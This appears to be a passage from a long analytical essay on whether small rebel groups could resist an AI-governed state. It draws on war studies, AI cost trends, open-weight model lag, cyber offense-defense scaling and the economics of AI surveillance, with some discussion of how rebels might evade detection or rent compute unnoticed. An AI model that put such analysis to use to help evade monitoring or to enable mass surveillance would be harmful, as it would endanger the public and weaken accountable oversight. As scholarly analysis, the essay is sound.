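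Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't say whether, overall, protection against catastrophe would be worth these risks. His argument calls only for the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, which is narrower than the control a dictator would want. But the surveillance needed to detect preparations for a massacre could also be used to find people planning a demonstration.

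Central control of AI could be divided among several governments. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that terrorists with AI could cause a catastrophe, but they oppose any one country seeking a monopoly on the most advanced AI. They expect its rivals to sabotage the project or start a wider conflict rather than accept permanent inferiority. Instead, they want rival states to deter one another and cooperate in keeping advanced AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, much as states have done with nuclear material. Under their proposal, power would remain divided between states, but each government would decide who in its country could have the most dangerous AI.

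No country could solve the problem alone. The state of fifty million might watch all its people perfectly and still lose millions of them to a disease released on another continent. Bostrom argues that if one malicious act could kill billions, the world could not accept even one government that refused to police its territory, whether or not it did so out of respect for privacy. So the argument gives little support to having one strong state among many weak ones.

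Some people who accept the premises think the resulting concentration of power might be tolerable. Advanced AI could make a country so rich that its rulers could give everyone a comfortable life for a tiny share of their wealth, and only a few of them would have to care enough to do it. But loyal AI would take away the people's power to remove rulers who didn't care. Bostrom raises the possibility that rulers could kill a large part of their own population because an AI police force can suppress any resistance and robots can do the work. He adds that such rulers would usually have less reason to do so, because they would already be secure and rich. A comparison between the danger from small groups and central control is incomplete if it leaves out the danger from the rulers.

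Control on this scale would also harm many innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, if the imaginary country had fifty plotters, it would imprison five thousand innocent people. Before any such attack, the public would know about the prisoners without having seen the danger, and the rebels in the border province would have thousands of the prisoners' angry relatives to recruit.

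## The case that rebels need only make rule too costly

For more than sixty years France held Indochina with a locally based army of about fifteen thousand men. After the Vietnamese began a guerrilla war in 1946, nearly two hundred thousand could not hold it, and in 1954 France gave up. The war never endangered France itself, because the Vietnamese could not invade it and had no wish to. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, the political scientist Andrew Mack (1975) used this war and several like it to explain how a weak side can win without defeating its opponent's army. If his explanation also holds for a state run by AI, the three hundred rebels would only have to keep going until the government decided that fighting them was not worth the trouble. They would not need an army or a weapon that kills millions.

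### Unequal stakes

Mack argues that the Vietnamese were fighting for their country, while France and later the United States could survive losing. Even in 1968, at the height of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam made up less than 0.25 per cent of the American population. The United States could have sent many more, but domestic politics prevented it. After the Tet offensive that year, a large communist attack that failed militarily, the government for the first time refused its generals' request for more men.

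A government fighting an enemy that can't conquer it has to justify spending money on the war rather than on something else. Voters accept higher taxes and conscription when they might be conquered, but otherwise they start to question the war, and so do soldiers. In the last years of the Vietnam War, some American soldiers mutinied, deserted or murdered officers who ordered dangerous patrols.

Mack argues that the losses rebels inflict matter only if they cause political trouble in the stronger country. Henry Kissinger summed up this kind of war in 1969: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only about 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina, yet the defeat left the French government unable to continue the war. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' organisation in the capital, and the rebels never regained the military initiative,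 but France still granted Algeria independence in 1962.

A dictatorship can hide its casualties and ban protest. Mack thought this would weaken the effect but not remove it, because members of a ruling elite also disagree about how to spend money. His example was Portugal, then a dictatorship fighting to keep its African colonies. Younger Portuguese officials wanted closer ties with Europe instead. In April 1974, after he had finished the article, Portuguese officers tired of the colonial wars overthrew the government. The colonies were independent within two years.

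### How the two strategies meet

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft thought that unequal stakes could not be the whole explanation. Strong states often act as if a small war threatened their survival. Britain fought two tiny South African republics in 1899 because it believed losing the Cape would endanger its hold on India. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why some of these wars end quickly and others drag on, or why weak sides have won more often over time.

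Arreguín-Toft took his cases mainly from Correlates of War, a data set of wars since the early nineteenth century. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states have other commitments. He kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In Vietnam, the United States was ahead by about fifty to one.

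The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars. Its success rate rose from about 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 20 per cent in the second half, about a third in the first half of the twentieth century, and just over half after 1950. But Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so in some of these victories the weaker side only survived.

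He explains the outcomes by whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. Guerrilla war is indirect, because guerrillas avoid pitched battles and wear their opponent down. What he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians, is also indirect. If both sides choose the same approach, the stronger side keeps its full advantage and should win quickly. If they choose opposite approaches, the war drags on, people who expected an easy victory lose patience, and the political pressure that Mack described takes effect.

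The results fit this fairly well. Stronger sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, while weaker sides won 63 per cent of those in which the two took opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average, against 4.9 years for the others.

The theory explains much less of the change over time. The two sides used opposite approaches in about 6 per cent of the wars before 1850 and 22 per cent of those after 1950. If weaker sides had won 24 per cent of same-approach wars and 63 per cent of opposite-approach wars throughout, that shift would have raised their overall success rate from about 26 to about 33 per cent. It actually rose by around 40 percentage points.

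Something else must have changed, and the decline of empire is an obvious candidate. By the 1950s colonies had come to bring their owners less profit and respect, so empires had less reason to fight for them. This would explain why rebels drove out so many colonial governments, but rebels whose rulers live in the same country can take little encouragement from it.

Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide and people who will help them, and a government can attack both. In the Caucasus, Muslim fighters held off the Russian army for almost thirty years from forests and mountain strongholds. The Russians cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and won in 1859. Arreguín-Toft finds that barbarism can defeat guerrillas too, by destroying the population that supports them. But he thinks it backfires on a victor who wants to govern afterwards, as in Algeria, where French torture increased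 local resistance and opposition in France.

### What soldiers in vehicles fail to learn

Another explanation of the same trend, proposed by the political scientist Jason Lyall and the American army officer Isaiah Wilson, is that armies became worse at fighting rebels because they acquired vehicles. This explanation is more troubling for a government that wants to police its country with machines. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. States won about four in five of those that began before the First World War, but only about two in five of those that began later.

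The study measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers an army had for each vehicle. The more mechanised an army was, the more likely it was to lose. States were also more likely to lose when they were foreign occupiers or when the rebels had foreign support. Rough terrain made no difference, and a state's power and type of government explained only part of the pattern.

Lyall and Wilson think the reason is information. A nineteenth-century army marched on foot and got much of its food from the people around it, so its soldiers had to deal with them every day and learned who was related to whom and who had recently left the village. A mechanised army brings its own fuel and food, lives on large bases and drives past the people it is supposed to control. It has trouble telling rebels from everyone else, so it punishes the wrong people and fails to reward those who help it. Neutral villagers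 may then join the rebels.

They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division relied heavily on armoured vehicles, while the 101st Airborne had far fewer and patrolled more on foot. The 101st learned more about the local population and had more success against the insurgents. But the divisions worked in different places. The 4th covered the area around Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where it would probably have met more hostility however its soldiers travelled.

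The wider data have a similar weakness. Armies acquired vehicles in the same decades that nationalist movements spread, modern rifles reached poor countries and colonial rule lost support. A statistical comparison can adjust for some of these changes, but it can't fully isolate the effect of vehicles.

Later tests of parts of the explanation have had mixed results. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. If mechanised armies struggle to identify rebels, they should kill more civilians by mistake, so this finding is some evidence against Lyall and Wilson's explanation. But vehicles may also make an army better at fighting, and the two effects could cancel out.

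Ryan Van Wie, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports that American armoured units had lower civilian casualty rates than units on foot or in lighter vehicles. One possible reason is that soldiers behind armour can more safely wait before they shoot. He cautions that this finding does not show whether armoured units help to win wars. Mehrl describes a continuing debate in which supporters of mechanised forces stress that they fight better, while critics stress that they gather less information. Relying on vehicles may well have deprived armies of useful information, but it probably does not explain most of the decline in states' success.

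### Occupiers and home governments

The most famous defeats, in Vietnam and Algeria, happened to foreign powers that could withdraw. The government of the imaginary country has nowhere to withdraw to, so these cases probably make its rebels' prospects look better than they are. Lyall and Wilson's finding that occupiers lose more often supports this. Arreguín-Toft expects his theory to apply to governments fighting their own rebels too, but he designed it for wars between states or coalitions. His list includes some domestic rebellions, such as the Taiping and Nien risings in China in the 1860s, and the Chinese government won both.

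Mack excluded from his argument conflicts in which both sides are fighting to survive. He wrote that the white settler regimes in Rhodesia and South Africa would be harder to beat than a much stronger empire, because they would debate how to fight the rebels but not whether to. White rule still ended in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994. Those governments depended on foreign trade and on the labour of the people they excluded from power, and a small white population had to supply many of their soldiers. AI might replace the workers and soldiers, but it could not replace all the trade.

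Other home governments have fallen because their forces stopped fighting for them. Fulgencio Batista's army was far larger than Fidel Castro's, but it was falling apart when he fled Cuba on 1 January 1959. In December 2024 Bashar al-Assad fled Syria less than two weeks after rebels began an offensive, because much of his army would not defend him. Both rulers lost through the kind of defection that Finnveden and colleagues expect loyal AI to prevent, not because they had decided that governing was no longer worth it. Rebels against an AI-governed state can therefore take little hope from these cases.

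A home government can still give up part of its territory. After decades of war, Sudan's rulers agreed to let the south vote on independence, and South Sudan became a separate country in 2011 while the same president stayed in power in Khartoum. If the three hundred wanted only independence for their province, they might persuade the government that keeping it was not worth the losses. But they want to remove the government, and its leaders would accept much heavier losses to prevent that.

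### Fighting an army of machines

Even for a province, the rebels would struggle to impose those costs by fighting the state's machines. Suppose the country's annual output is $1 trillion and a patrol robot costs $50,000. Destroying a thousand robots a year would cost the state $50 million, or 0.005 per cent of output. To cost it 1 per cent, the rebels would have to destroy 200,000 a year, or nearly 550 a day. Because machines would do the fighting, the state would also have no military funerals, conscription or mutinies, so most of the political damage that Mack described would disappear.

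A government with a machine army could also keep fighting a few hundred rebels indefinitely as a routine expense, whereas Arreguín-Toft's theory depends on people losing patience with a war that was supposed to be short. His data would record that stalemate as a loss for the state, even though the rebels would govern nothing. The government would have less reason to negotiate, and the war might continue for a generation because it burdened the rulers so little.

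The rebels could attack people and public services instead, as groups with cheap drones already do. That would hurt more, but it could also make the public feel that its survival was at stake. Mack points out that the Nazi attack on Britain temporarily narrowed the country's political and social divisions. Arreguín-Toft likewise finds that bombing campaigns meant to break an enemy's will tend to strengthen it. So the rebels would have to choose between attacking machines, which few voters would care about, and attacking people, which might unite the country against them. Whether serious harm to civilians would eventually turn them against the government depends partly on whether an automated state still needs their support.

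Foreign governments can put pressure on a state even if none of its soldiers die. The Netherlands gave up its war in Indonesia partly because the United States threatened to withdraw the Marshall Plan aid that was rebuilding Dutch industry. An AI-governed state that imported its computer chips could face a similar threat to its chip supply. The rebels would have to persuade a foreign government to take their side, which might be easier if the state killed many civilians on camera.

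Rebels' chances also depend on how brutal the state is willing to be. In 1900, Boer commanders in South Africa kept fighting as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to treat their families decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out such a policy, or tell newspapers about it. AI loyal only to a dictator would do neither, but AI loyal to a constitution should refuse an illegal order. Guerrillas might therefore have a better chance against a constitutional AI-governed state than against a dictatorship with the same machines.

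It is harder to predict whether machines would repeat the mistake that Lyall and Wilson attribute to mechanised armies. A robot that patrolled a village without speaking to anyone would gather less information than a soldier on foot, and its human commanders might not notice what they were missing. But the state could also put an AI system in every village that spoke the local dialect, remembered every family and stayed permanently, whereas American soldiers went home after a year. Cameras and phone records would add information that no foot patrol ever had. Villagers might still keep quiet if they hated the government or feared the rebels' revenge, but they would probably tell more to a machine that stayed to protect them than to one that passed through twice a day.

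Loyal machines might make the greatest difference to a state that occupied another country. It could keep a garrison there for decades without conscripting its voters' sons or sending them to fight. It would still have to pay for the machines and might lose foreign allies, but much of the pressure that drove France out of Algeria would be gone.

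## Whether a lead in AI protects the state that holds it

A state could use machines to hold a province for decades only if the rebels did not soon have equally good machines, but AI gets cheaper quickly. The cost of training a program to recognise the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, used figures like these to work out who gains when AI becomes cheaper to make.

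The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls because a dollar buys more computing and better algorithms need less of it. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing a dollar bought from AI chips doubled about every two years. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If both trends held for large language models, training costs would fall by a factor of about 3.6 each year. A model that cost $100 million to train, roughly what GPT-4 reportedly cost in 2023, would then come within the three hundred rebels' budget of a million dollars in just over three and a half years. This is only a rough guide, because language models may not follow the trend for image recognition.

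### How falling costs help both sides

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing to train it and f improves as chips and algorithms improve. An improvement in f has two effects. More people can reach a given level of performance because it costs less, which the paper calls the access effect. The biggest spenders can also reach levels nobody has reached before, because the same money buys more performance. This is the performance effect.

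They illustrate this with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, who all want to train a model with some new capability. At first none of them can afford to. As costs fall, the large company becomes able to afford it, then the smaller one, and finally the individual. But by then the large company's models can do much more.

If the capability is dangerous, the leader will therefore usually encounter it first and have some time to prepare. In the imaginary country, the state would know what the rebels' AI could soon do because its own AI could already do it.

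The leaders' advantage has grown faster than this simple model implies. Their spending on computing rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and they have become reluctant to publish their methods. But the simple model also assumes that everyone has to train their own AI. The three hundred don't, because they can download an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train. How soon they get one that is good enough depends on when somebody releases it.

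The leading state might also fail to notice what its own AI can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after many people have started using a model. Some specialised models also need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for the language model GPT-3. A small laboratory could therefore build a dangerous specialised tool before any large company or government had seen one like it.

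### When better AI stops helping

Having better AI gives a state little advantage once both sides' AI is good enough for the job. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. For example, programs could already read more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly in the early 2000s, so later progress hardly mattered for that task. Rebels might use AI to write recruitment leaflets in the local language. Once a free model can make a leaflet as persuasive as a leaflet can be, the state's better model gives it no advantage in writing replies.

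The state would still have more copies of its AI, enough to answer every leaflet within minutes and write to each villager individually. The rebels' ten copies could not keep up. Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage in numbers to last even if AI capabilities reach a ceiling, because it depends on how much computing power each side owns.

In some contests, a small lead gives a large advantage. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take nearly all the profit, and a small lead might also decide a direct fight between the state's machines and the rebels'. But the rebels would avoid such fights and look for places where the state wasn't using its best AI.

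Progress in AI as a whole might also level off. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. If progress stopped, the free models would catch up, and the state's only remaining advantage in AI would be that it could run more copies.

A lead can also fail to protect a state in a field that favours attack. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model. The state could then have better models, and more copies of them, and still be unable to protect its people.

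### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that whether a field favours attack can depend on how much the two sides have invested, so a fixed ratio, such as forty dollars of defence for every dollar of attack, can mislead. Defending half of a border may be nearly useless, because the attacker can go round, while defending all of it may be very effective. France fortified only part of its eastern border before the Second World War, and Germany invaded through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

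Their example for computer security is a system with ten unknown flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the two sides search independently, and a flaw is useful to the attackers only if the defenders have not found it too. If the attackers put in A units of effort and the defenders put in D, with neither above ten, the attackers end up with A × (10 − D)/10 useful flaws on average. The table applies this formula to the rebels and the state.

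| Rebels' effort | Useful flaws if the state makes the same effort | Useful flaws if the state makes ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the two sides put equal effort into finding flaws, more effort helps the rebels at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. After five units of effort each, more effort helps the state, because it has found so many flaws that the rebels know of few it has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A state that puts in ten times the rebels' effort passes the turning point when the rebels have put in only half a unit, and is completely safe by the time they have put in one. So the state's wealth may matter more than the quality of its AI, as long as it spends the money on looking for flaws.

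The example assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but programmers add them to real systems all the time. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defenders know about it, although someone still has to install the repair. If the state found nine of the ten flaws and the rebels found all ten, the remaining one might be enough for a serious attack. On the other hand, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when the two sides tend to find the same flaws. Rebels using an older model related to the state's own would probably rediscover many flaws that the state had already repaired.

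The defenders eventually win because the number of flaws is finite. Missile defence seems to work differently, since any interceptor can miss. If the state fires three interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, an average of 0.8 missiles get through out of a hundred, and eight out of a thousand, even though the state has kept its three-to-one advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms might eventually become easier with scale, because a defending drone can wait in the air and stop several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

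### How far behind the free models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index of AI ability, according to a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In an earlier version of the same comparison, Epoch AI found a lag of three months. The lag varies by skill, and *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

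The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The gap may not keep closing. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and the institute cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that in a later British and American test, Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on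 offensive cyber tasks.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It concluded that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months might be closer to eight.

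All these figures give the age of the closed model that a new open model has just matched, not the time the open model will need to match today's best. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index of AI ability in June 2026, a level that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody could know when an open model would reach that score.

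### What a lag is worth

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four months. The state's model can then do tasks twice as long as the rebels' model can if its lead is four months, and 64 times as long if its lead is 24 months, which is six doublings. If the state's model can do a task that takes an expert twenty hours, the rebels' model can do a ten-hour task with a four-month lag, but only a task of less than twenty minutes with a 24-month lag.

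The result depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an older estimate for cyber tasks of one doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the two lags would amount to factors of only 1.4 and 8. If progress sped up to a doubling every two months, even a four-month lag would amount to a factor of 4.

A state whose model can complete tasks twice as long as the rebels' model can is not twice as strong in a fight, because the value of its lead depends on the attack. If an attack needs eight hours of expert work, both models can do it, and the state's lead does not stop the rebels from trying. If it needs fifteen hours, only the state's model can do it, and the lead matters a great deal. If it needs forty, neither can. Even a 64-fold lead could be irrelevant if the rebels' plan needed only ten minutes of expert work and a lot of explosives. Task length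 also leaves out money, fighters, weapons and the enemy's response. AISI ran even its longer cyber tests on simulated networks that nobody was actively defending.

The rebels will usually be further behind than the best free model, because they also need computers to run it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that it often takes only a couple of years for a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster to become possible on a laptop with a good gaming chip. Her estimate suggests that rebels with only such laptops would be about two years behind, which is the case with a factor of 64.

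Three hundred people in hiding could afford to rent larger computers. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A million dollars would pay for more than twenty thousand attempts with GLM-5.2. But the company that owned the computers might ask who its customers were or notice what they were doing, so the group may have to choose between weaker AI and a greater risk of discovery.

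Owning more computers also improves the state's AI. Bengio and colleagues describe how models do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. If both sides had the same model, the state could let each copy think for longer and get better answers.

However, the state can waste its lead if it is slow to install its best AI in the systems it needs to protect. A government that bought new software for its power stations every two years might be protecting them with AI older than the model the rebels downloaded last week, even if a laboratory in the capital had the best AI in the world.

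### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". During this time the state knows what attackers will soon be able to do, and can prepare. It can use its best AI to build defences, but many useful preparations need no AI. For example, it could teach water company staff what attacks to expect, stockpile protective equipment against an epidemic, or plan how to restore services after an attack succeeds.

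She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can get better at predicting it before it exists. Suppose the state needs eighteen months to replace vulnerable equipment in its power grid. If it started when its own AI first showed the dangerous capability, and open models caught up four months later, the grid would be exposed for fourteen months. If tests gave eight months' warning before the capability appeared, and developers delayed the open models by six months, the state would finish the work just as those models caught up.

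*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that governments reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, because preventing the spread blocks useful applications along with harmful ones and becomes harder as more developers build advanced AI. But Corsi and colleagues point out that communities with limited access to AI may be unable to use it for defence. In the imaginary country, these would probably include the border province.

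A buffer of four months, or even two years, may be too short. Toner herself says she would not like our chances if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once. She also mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because attackers would already have the models.

A more basic objection is that some threats may have no defence, however long the state has to prepare. Against a weapon like Bostrom's "easy nukes", the buffer would only postpone the disaster. The delay would still help. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent once the capability had spread, a two-year delay would avoid a risk of about 4 per cent, and somebody might find a defence in the meantime. But the state could not rely on preparing and then letting the capability spread. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments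 may have to restrict such capabilities before they become widely available, and that even this might not control them fully.

### Controlling chips and model weights

A state that wanted to keep a wide lead in AI could try to control the chips that run AI and the models' weights (their trained parameters). Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep both from terrorists. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft, and adding safeguards that make models harder to misuse.

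Chip controls work best against large projects. Training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. Toner thinks export controls could realistically limit how many organisations can build such large computing clusters, but would be useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. The number of chips a group has also limits how many copies of a model it can run. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. Such controls could limit rebels to a handful of copies even if they had an excellent model.

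Weights are harder to control because they are easy to copy. No government can recall a published model, and Corsi and colleagues note that users can retrain it for new purposes or compress it to run on small devices. The state could forbid its own companies to publish their models, but it has no authority over foreign companies. Both models AISI tested came from Chinese companies, and a state of fifty million people could not have stopped their release. A foreign spy or a disloyal engineer could also copy the state's own secret models.

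These controls would have drawbacks even if they worked. AISI notes that users can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. A country that banned these models would lose these benefits, and its hospitals and small companies would depend more on a few large suppliers.

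Controls on a given AI capability would also have to become stricter over time as the capability became cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first the authorities could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. If AI costs kept falling by a factor of 3.6 a year, a capability that now needs ten thousand chips would cost no more than eight of them after five or six years, and inspections that began with data centres would have to extend to people's homes.

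Using better AI for defence can be intrusive too. Pilz and colleagues point out that defensive AI might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act on them without waiting for human approval. Protecting citizens from AI-written manipulation might mean reading their private messages. A state with a large lead can therefore still be poorly protected if its laws or citizens do not allow these uses.

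Toner favours limited delays, such as keeping new capabilities private for months or a few years, and urgent preparation in the meantime. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* is more hostile to controls on the spread of AI, which it calls brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. It prefers to spread defences across society, but admits that governments have been reluctant to fund this, partly because restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large. It warns that governments that keep putting off this work may later be forced into controls that are harsher and less effective.

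## Whether the state could find rebels before they act

A state that cannot keep capable AI away from its opponents could try to watch them instead. Forethought argues that a dominant institution would be safe because its loyal AI agents could watch everyone as closely as necessary. *AGI and Lock-in* gives figures for the most extreme version, in which every person has their own AI watcher. In 2022, eight A100 chips, then among the best for AI, cost about $10 an hour to rent. Together they did at least a thousand trillion calculations a second, which is probably at least as much computing as a human brain does. If an AI system as capable as a person ran on those chips, it could watch a citizen at least as well as a loyal human who was always with them.

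### What it would cost to watch everyone

At $10 an hour, one watcher running around the clock costs $87,600 a year. Watching a million suspects would cost about $88 billion a year, and watching all eight billion people on Earth about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. The imaginary country of fifty million people would need about $4.4 trillion a year to watch everyone, but its annual output is only $1 trillion. It also could not have bought enough chips in 2022, when the whole world had only enough to run a few million watchers.

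But the price of computing has been falling, by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade according to estimates Forethought cites. Pilz and colleagues' figure for AI chips, a halving about every two years, is within that range. At that rate, the same computing would cost about $2.50 an hour in 2026, or $22,000 per watcher per year, and watching everyone in the imaginary country would still take slightly more than the country's entire output. A thousandfold fall from the 2022 price would cut the cost to $4.4 billion for that country and about $0.7 trillion for the world. That would take about 20 years at Pilz and colleagues' rate, 12 at the fastest rate Forethought cites and nearly 40 at the slowest. Today's chips are approaching physical limits, which could slow the fall, but AGI might speed it up and also make the state much richer.

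Bostrom considers a cheaper system, in which simpler software passes suspicious recordings to human officers. He assumes a price of $140 per person per year to illustrate what it would cost to cover the whole world. At $2.50 an hour, $140 a year would pay for a human-level watcher to monitor each person for about nine minutes a day, with nothing left for cameras or networks.

A state could combine the two approaches, using simple software to check everybody and assigning full-time watchers only to the people it flags. If the software flagged one person in a thousand, the imaginary state would need 50,000 watchers. They would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of output, and use 0.5 per cent of its ten million AI copies. So a rich state could probably afford close surveillance quite soon, provided the software flags the right people.

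### Why most of the suspects would be innocent

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting against the state. A system that flags 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be plotters, because innocent people outnumber plotters by about 100,000 to one.

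A second check of the same quality, applied only to the flagged people, would leave about 980 plotters and 100 innocent people. That list would be good enough to act on, but only if the two checks' mistakes were independent. Often they would be the same mistakes. A woman who phones her rebel brother every week will look like a plotter to any system that has the same phone records. So will a journalist who interviews rebels, or a shopkeeper with several rebel customers. Two systems trained on the same police files could also make the same errors about what a plotter is like, and two copies of one model would give the same result in almost every case.

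If a tenth of the wrongly flagged people look guilty in this lasting way, the second check leaves about 10,000 innocent people on the list instead of 100, and plotters make up less than 9 per cent of it. To do better, the state would need a different kind of evidence, such as information from people who know the suspect.

The number of innocent people flagged also depends on how often the system judges people and whether it repeats its mistakes. If it reassessed everyone each month at the same error rate, and its mistakes were independent from one month to the next, it would flag about 1.2 million innocent people in a year. If it made the same mistakes every month, it would keep flagging the same 100,000, who would live under permanent suspicion.

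An AI-governed state could afford to investigate many more suspects thoroughly than today's police can. Spending forty hours on each of 100,000 suspects would occupy more than two thousand human officers for a year, but AI investigators could do it for about $10 million at $2.50 an hour. A false alarm could then lead to a few days of closer attention, which the innocent person might never notice, instead of an arrest. But a government afraid of an imminent attack might not wait for the investigation to finish.

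Forethought expects the state to learn from every mistake it notices, but some mistakes are hard to notice. The state finds out that it has missed a plotter only when the plotter acts or someone else reports them, and it may never find out that a person it imprisoned had planned nothing. Real plots are also so rare that the state's systems would have few examples to learn from.

The two checks together would miss about twenty plotters. A state could survive their attacks if they had commercial drones, but perhaps not if they had a weapon that could kill millions.

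### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Governments already use AI to watch their citizens, and economists have measured some of the effects. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. Among nearly three million government purchasing contracts, they found about 28,000 between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

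Security agencies bought more facial recognition AI in the three months after an episode of unrest. The places with the most facial recognition are therefore often those with the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless even if it works. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues worked out which local weather conditions, such as rain and thunder, made unrest more likely on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places whose police had already bought more AI.

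Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on it where the police's stock of facial-recognition AI was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical difference between places) larger. Where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect was reduced by about half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools also made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run places buying more technology.

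A year after buying the AI, the police were also hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small step towards the imaginary state in which machines replace the officers who might refuse an order.

Unlike the weather, the police's earlier purchases were not a matter of chance. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest or local politicians' career ambitions could explain the pattern and found no sign that they did, but some other difference between places could still contribute. They also say their results don't mean that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

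This evidence is more seriously limited for armed rebellion because the study counted public protests, demands and threats such as calls for a boycott, often over ordinary complaints. Unrest that depends on the weather is probably easier to discourage than a committed group in hiding. But these systems mostly matched faces, using software from the 2010s, while the imaginary state's AI could also read messages, follow a person's habits over months and ask questions.

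A government without its own AI industry can import such tools. Beraja and colleagues found that companies became three times as likely to start exporting after winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest. They also produced nearly 50 per cent more software over the following two years, including products for private customers. Spending on political surveillance therefore helped pay for better AI, some of which was exported.

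### Phones, rebels and informers in Iraq

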